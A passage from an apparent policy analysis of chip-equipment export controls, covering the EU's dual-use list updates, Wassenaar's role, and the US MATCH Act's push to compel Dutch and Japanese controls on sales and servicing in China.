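The Commission was also unhappy about members negotiating alone. Its white paper warns that members with special technological strengths face growing pressure from allies to adopt controls based on the allies' own security assessments, and that the countries affected may threaten retaliation. This closely fits the Dutch case, though the paper does not criticise The Hague for its deal with Washington. The Commission wanted members to use the weight of the single market in such talks with other countries. It also had a legal interest, because it would have to defend a Dutch control against a challenge from another country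 at the World Trade Organization.

### How the blocked items reached the EU list

The EU's common list, Annex I of the dual-use regulation, normally follows the export-control regimes. Article 17 lets the Commission amend the list by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within two months. But the changes must reflect commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the regimes, so when Russia vetoed an item, the Commission had no regime decision to copy into the list.

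The white paper offered two ways to get around this. The EU could pass a full law through the Parliament and the Council, or the Commission could use a delegated act if member states confirmed that they had made their own commitments. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), the governments called the full legislative route unsuitable and asked the Commission to examine Article 17. They also insisted that national controls remain a member-state power.

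On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission adopted Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 on 8 September, and neither the Parliament nor the Council objected. Hogan Lovells noted that the regulation was the first annual update to include items that the regimes' members had not agreed on. Those items have their own "500 series" of codes.

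Chip-making equipment is mostly under code 3B501. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists these new entries:

- lithography equipment
- dry-etching equipment
- deposition equipment, including machines that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon germanium
- masks and pellicles for EUV lithography
- scanning electron microscopes (3B503)
- equipment for testing wafers at very low temperatures (3B504)

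The list also covers technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, a design for the most advanced chips. The newest immersion scanners moved from the Dutch list to this list's lithography entry.

The legal basis is open to question. The European Commission acknowledged in its memorandum that some of the commitments concerned items not yet on Wassenaar's list. It reads Article 17 to mean that a commitment counts if the member states accept it, even when the regime as a whole does not. A critic could answer that a state does not accept something "as a member" of a body that has failed to adopt it. Cyprus is a further difficulty, since it belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar. The regulation also has no expiry date, although the Council had talked of adding items "temporarily".

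Despite these objections, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counted the Wassenaar commitments among the proper uses of the Commission's power, which ran for five years from September 2021, and sought a five-year extension. The Commission also used the method again. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September that the next update would combine regime decisions from 2025 with additional commitments that member states had accepted within Wassenaar. The new entries include single-wafer cleaning machines and equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) also lists equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, and gives 20 November 2026 as the date the update took effect.

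A common list stops exporters from avoiding controls by sending listed items through a neighbouring member state. It does less to protect the Netherlands from outside pressure. The Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis called the 2025 step "vital for the economic security of European companies", and Holland High Tech presents it as a way to spare individual countries such pressure. But national authorities still decide on licences, so the US government can still press the Dutch government over a particular sale. The EU has since objected to American attempts to set Europe's China policy, as Euronews reported in *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

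### Wassenaar as a place to draft controls

Bromley and Maletta's most practical argument for Wassenaar is that it still helps governments write controls that the regime itself cannot adopt. Members discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing there, and these later appeared on national and EU control lists. National experts can compare technical thresholds at Wassenaar even when Russia blocks the final decision.

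The argument is stronger for quantum technology and 3D printing than for chip-making equipment. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan had already made the main choices on chip equipment among themselves, so later talks at Wassenaar about the scanners could only refine those controls and win support for them.

The EU also has a good legal reason to keep Wassenaar, even if Russia never lifts another veto. The Commission could list the blocked items by delegated act only because member states had accepted commitments as members of a regime. If Wassenaar ended without a replacement, the EU would lose this fast route for most conventional dual-use goods and would need a new law or a new regime to restore it.

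American disengagement could weaken the drafting work. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments", according to Bromley and Maletta. The United States remains a member, but its experts have been an important source of proposals, including the quantum controls that Russia reportedly blocked in 2023. *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the United States had already adopted many of the controls in the EU's 2025 update.

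Members have continued to update the controls so far. They revised the Wassenaar list in December 2025, and the EU's 2026 update included new commitments from its own members. But controls can take years to draft, and work on some of these probably began before March 2025, so the effect of a smaller American role may not show until later lists. European and American controls could then diverge further. *A Tale of Two Systems* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2024) found considerable differences between them even while cooperation was growing. If American experts stay away from the technical meetings, Washington will also have fewer chances to persuade its allies before it turns to pressure.

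## Gaps in the controls and the dispute over compelling allies

American critics of the January 2023 understanding complain that the Dutch and Japanese controls came late and still let Chinese chipmakers buy too much. The evidence partly supports both complaints. The remedy now before Congress is more contentious because it would apply American rules to Dutch and Japanese companies if their governments do not tighten their own controls.

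### Late controls and Chinese purchases

After the three governments agreed, Chinese buyers had about six months before Japan's list took effect and seven before the Dutch list did. ASML's older immersion scanners, the 1970i and 1980i, stayed off the Dutch list until September 2024. Just Security reports that Chinese firms rushed to stockpile older models in the meantime and have since used them to make more advanced chips through repeated exposure. It gives no figures for the purchases.

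ASML already needed an American licence for at least some sales of the older scanners before the Dutch acted, although the same article describes them as unlicensed until then. The American requirement probably dates from October 2023, when the United States extended its controls to much more chip-making equipment, according to CSIS's March 2025 paper *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. If so, any Chinese factory could buy these scanners without a licence for about nine months after the understanding, not nineteen.

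ASML has told investors to expect about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, a news report. This does not show that the controls failed, since they were meant to leave much of the trade in older technology alone, but it does show how much ASML could lose. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that the American bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, of 10 percent of ASML's 2028 revenue, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese news report.

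Evidence on what China can now produce comes mostly from people with a stake in the answer. *Just Security* expects China to overtake Taiwan by 2027 as the largest producer of "foundational" chips, the older kinds used in cars and refrigerators. Most of these fall outside the 2022 thresholds, so the forecast is weak evidence of whether the controls have slowed China's advanced chipmaking. On advanced chips, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) quotes its chairman, Brian Mast, as saying that without American and allied tools "China can't make their own chips", and probably could not for years. ASML argues that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report based on the trade paper Digitimes.

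Mast and ASML could both be right. A cutoff might hurt Chinese chipmakers for several years and also give Chinese toolmakers the customers they need to catch up.

### Powers that allies lack

The Dutch and Japanese controls apply to listed machines. The United States also restricts sales to particular buyers through its Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that may receive American goods only under licence. Huawei, the memory-chip maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura are on the list.

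CSIS found that allies had few comparable controls in March 2025. The EU and its members had no export controls on named buyers and had to use sanctions law instead. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could restrict named buyers, but on narrower grounds. Japan's list, for example, covers only organisations involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. No ally had publicly put such controls on Chinese AI or chip companies.

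This gap matters most for unlisted goods. Dutch officials can refuse a licence for a listed scanner because of who is buying it, but an unlisted pump or spare part ordered by SMIC normally needs no licence. Allies' catch-all rules mostly concern weapons of mass destruction and military uses. The American rules of October 2022 also cover unlisted goods bound for an advanced chip factory in China. They require American citizens and companies to get a licence before assisting production there, even if the goods involved are entirely foreign.

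CSIS acknowledges that weak laws only partly explain the gaps in the controls, and concludes that allies' enforcement capacity and willingness to act also matter. The Netherlands and Japan could add more machines to their control lists under the laws they used in 2023, and Japan's law dates from 1949.

The 2023 understanding also left out Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which CSIS counts among the countries that control chokepoints in the supply chain. The common EU list has since closed part of the gap left by Germany. Taiwan's trade agreement with Washington goes further, requiring Taiwan to write the American foreign direct product rule into its own regulations, according to *Just Security*. When CSIS surveyed South Korea, it had no controls on advanced chip technology that applied to all of China.

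### How American rules reach foreign machines

The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology or software, or with equipment derived from that technology. The US government widened the rule partly because Chinese firms were getting controlled equipment and parts from American companies through foreign partners.

In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to foreign chip-making equipment containing any amount of US-origin chips. A chip counts as US-origin if American machines helped to make it, so CSIS concludes that "effectively all chips on earth" qualify. The change largely solves the problem Wolf described, in which foreign toolmakers escape US controls by replacing their American parts. It also makes the US claim to jurisdiction much harder for allies to accept, because the American contribution to a Dutch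 machine could be very small.

For now, US regulations include licence exemptions for allied toolmaking countries. The Commerce Department has not substantively updated its controls on chips and chip-making equipment since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, and the Trump administration has considered loosening them. The push to use the rule against allied toolmakers has come from Congress.

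### What the MATCH Act would require

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. Senator Pete Ricketts followed on 13 April with the Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which has the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, among its sponsors. The bill sets out a sequence:

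1. The Commerce and State Departments identify the "chokepoint" equipment that China and other countries of concern cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. They also identify the Chinese factories to restrict.
2. They ask each allied country that makes such equipment to control its sale throughout China, and to restrict sales and servicing at the listed factories.
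3. By a deadline, they either certify to Congress that every such country has complied or name the ones that have not.
4. For the countries they name, the US government imposes the controls itself.

An ally may use different legal means if they have "the same practical effect". The definition covers any toolmaking country that is not a country of concern, so it could also include Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.

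The House committee softened the bill before approving it on 22 April. The table compares the House bill as introduced, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), with the replacement text for the committee's vote, U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| Provision | As introduced | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
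| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Allied licensing of sales to listed factories | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry of the act | After five years | After five years |

The introduced bill covers all immersion DUV scanners regardless of overlay error. The committee text refers instead to entries on the US control list, but appears to have much the same effect. Both versions exempt existing factories in China owned by companies based elsewhere, such as a South Korean memory-chip maker.

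Congressional negotiators have since changed the terms again. According to Faisal, the version meant for the annual defence bill restores the original 150-day deadline for allies and would require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted tools in China, instead of banning such servicing outright. The 240-day deadline in some accounts comes from the House committee text.

Under the committee text, Washington may lift its controls after an ally adopts matching ones, but must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own, "including through licensing administration policies or practices". Dutch officials could therefore lose control over ASML's exports by approving too many sales, even if Dutch law stayed the same. This would revive much of the pressure behind the case-by-case veto Washington had in CoCom, though not the veto itself.

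The committee text also bars any extension that would harm American companies' technology leadership relative to companies in allied countries. Supporters can defend this as equal treatment, but the provision makes the bill harder to present as purely a security measure.

### One scanner and its next service visit

Suppose a Chinese-owned factory bought a 1980i scanner in early 2023 and now uses it to make advanced chips. The machine needs recalibration and a new part, and ASML plans to send a Dutch engineer.

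The 2024 Dutch licence requirement does not apply to the original sale, which is complete. But the engineer would need a licence to supply related software, technology, or upgrades that raise the scanner's output, because the Dutch list also covers these. Simple recalibration or supplying an unlisted part probably would not require a licence, because the Netherlands has no general equivalent of the American rule on services.

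Under current US rules, an American engineer would need a licence for the same visit, and so would a shipment of American parts to the factory. The rule for engineers does not cover the Dutch engineer, who is not a "US person". The US could claim authority over a new European part because it contains a chip, but the exemptions for allied countries may remove the need for a US licence. ASML may therefore be able to do the work with European staff and parts.

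Under the MATCH Act, the engineer's nationality would no longer matter. The bill defines servicing to include remote help, repairs, calibration, software updates, training and troubleshooting. As introduced, it would have led the US government to refuse permission for the visit unless the Netherlands had already adopted a matching rule. If the Netherlands had done so, ASML would have applied to The Hague and been refused there.

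The committee text requires a licence but is unclear about how officials should decide. One clause requires them to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to sales, or only that American and allied officials must use the same test. The clause's final wording may matter more to ASML than the deadline, because it could determine whether the company can keep maintaining machines it has already sold.

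Complying with US law could then put ASML in breach of Chinese law. In April 2026 China issued its Regulations on Countering Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction by Foreign States. According to *Just Security*, these allow the Chinese authorities to prohibit foreign companies operating in China from complying with foreign rules that the authorities consider unjustified. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by keeping the engineer at home to comply with US law.

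### The case for compulsion

Supporters argue that current US rules hold back American toolmakers while allied competitors keep selling. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026) calls this the "allied gap". Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026) makes a similar case for the 150-day deadline. Supporters can also point to the CSIS finding that allies have some legal power to go further. If allies have not used that power, a deadline might lead them to act when more talks would not.

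They have a better argument on servicing, because a new export control does not remove scanners that Chinese firms bought before it took effect. Restricting repairs and software updates is one of the few ways to limit how useful those machines remain. However, the bill's grace period repeats part of the original mistake. Allies would have at least 150 days to respond, and Chinese factories could use that time to stock up on spare parts and on machines that are still easy to buy. The drafters recognised this risk and required officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling before they can extend the deadline.

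*Just Security* defends compelling allies by citing a Cold War precedent. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act, threatened to end all American military, economic and financial assistance to any country that allowed exports of controlled technology to the Soviet bloc. The act backed up CoCom, which was formally voluntary. According to the article, the MATCH Act would play the same role for a new group of toolmaking countries, while the STRIDE Act would provide the diplomacy.

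The Battle Act shows that Washington has combined cooperation with threats before, but it is a weak guide to the MATCH Act. It put a condition on American aid, which Congress was free to withhold, whereas the MATCH Act would regulate goods that a foreign company makes and sells. CoCom also existed by 1951, and its members agreed its lists by consensus. The new toolmakers' group does not exist yet, and Washington would decide whether its partners' controls were strict enough.

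### Objections from allies

The Dutch government told *Politico* that the bill's reach is unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported on the same day, 18 November, that the government objects over both sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. Members of the Dutch parliament have backed the government, and some want European measures to protect the company, according to 快科技.

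On 27 November the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). He also argued that the bill would damage American interests.

The sovereignty objection is stronger against some parts of the bill than others. The bill would let Washington restrict what foreign toolmakers may do with essential American components. Governments, including the Dutch, often attach conditions to their own exports, so the Dutch have less reason to object to this method. The bill would also let Washington claim authority over a whole Dutch scanner because some of its chips came from a factory with American equipment, which is much harder to justify.

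The EU has taken the Dutch side. After EU trade ministers met on 30 November, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, insisted that controls between allies should be "agreed not imposed", according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026). Trade ministers from other member states have also publicly criticised the bill, 葉 reports. Šefčovič called the EU's controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews. Even if that is true, he is not addressing the main American complaint, which is about sales and repairs that European law allows.

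It is less clear whether Japan would match the controls, seek an exemption or openly oppose the bill. The bill would put Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon under similar pressure to ASML, but the public dispute has been mostly between Washington and European governments. An American ultimatum fits poorly with Japan's 2024 policy review, and China has already retaliated against Japan.

*Just Security* argues that allies could avoid the conflict with Chinese law by adopting matching controls themselves, which would make American extraterritorial rules unnecessary and remove China's basis for invoking the April regulations. It calls this "an assertion of sovereignty", but that description is convincing only if allies are free to refuse, and under the MATCH Act the United States would impose the same controls if they did. Matching controls would also not protect allies from other forms of retaliation.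 When the Dutch moved closer to American policy through their own law, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned that China "won't just swallow this".

### The fight over the defence bill

Supporters hope to use the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The full House had approved its version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Conservative groups including American Compass and Heritage Action urged House leaders to include stronger chip controls in the final text.

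On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip measures for the defence bill. Faisal lists three measures, the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, though Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) does not name them. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, and Scott's approval was the last one needed. Senator Jim Banks then said that export control legislation from Ricketts, the MATCH Act's Senate sponsor, was "baked into" the defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The MATCH Act therefore appears to be in the bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

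The White House has kept some distance from the bill. A senior European official said in 葉's report that when the EU raised its concerns, the administration replied only that Congress was behind it. Lawmakers dropped an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The Dutch government is still trying to stop the current bill, and its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington in the week of 7 December. The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) called the trip a last-minute effort.
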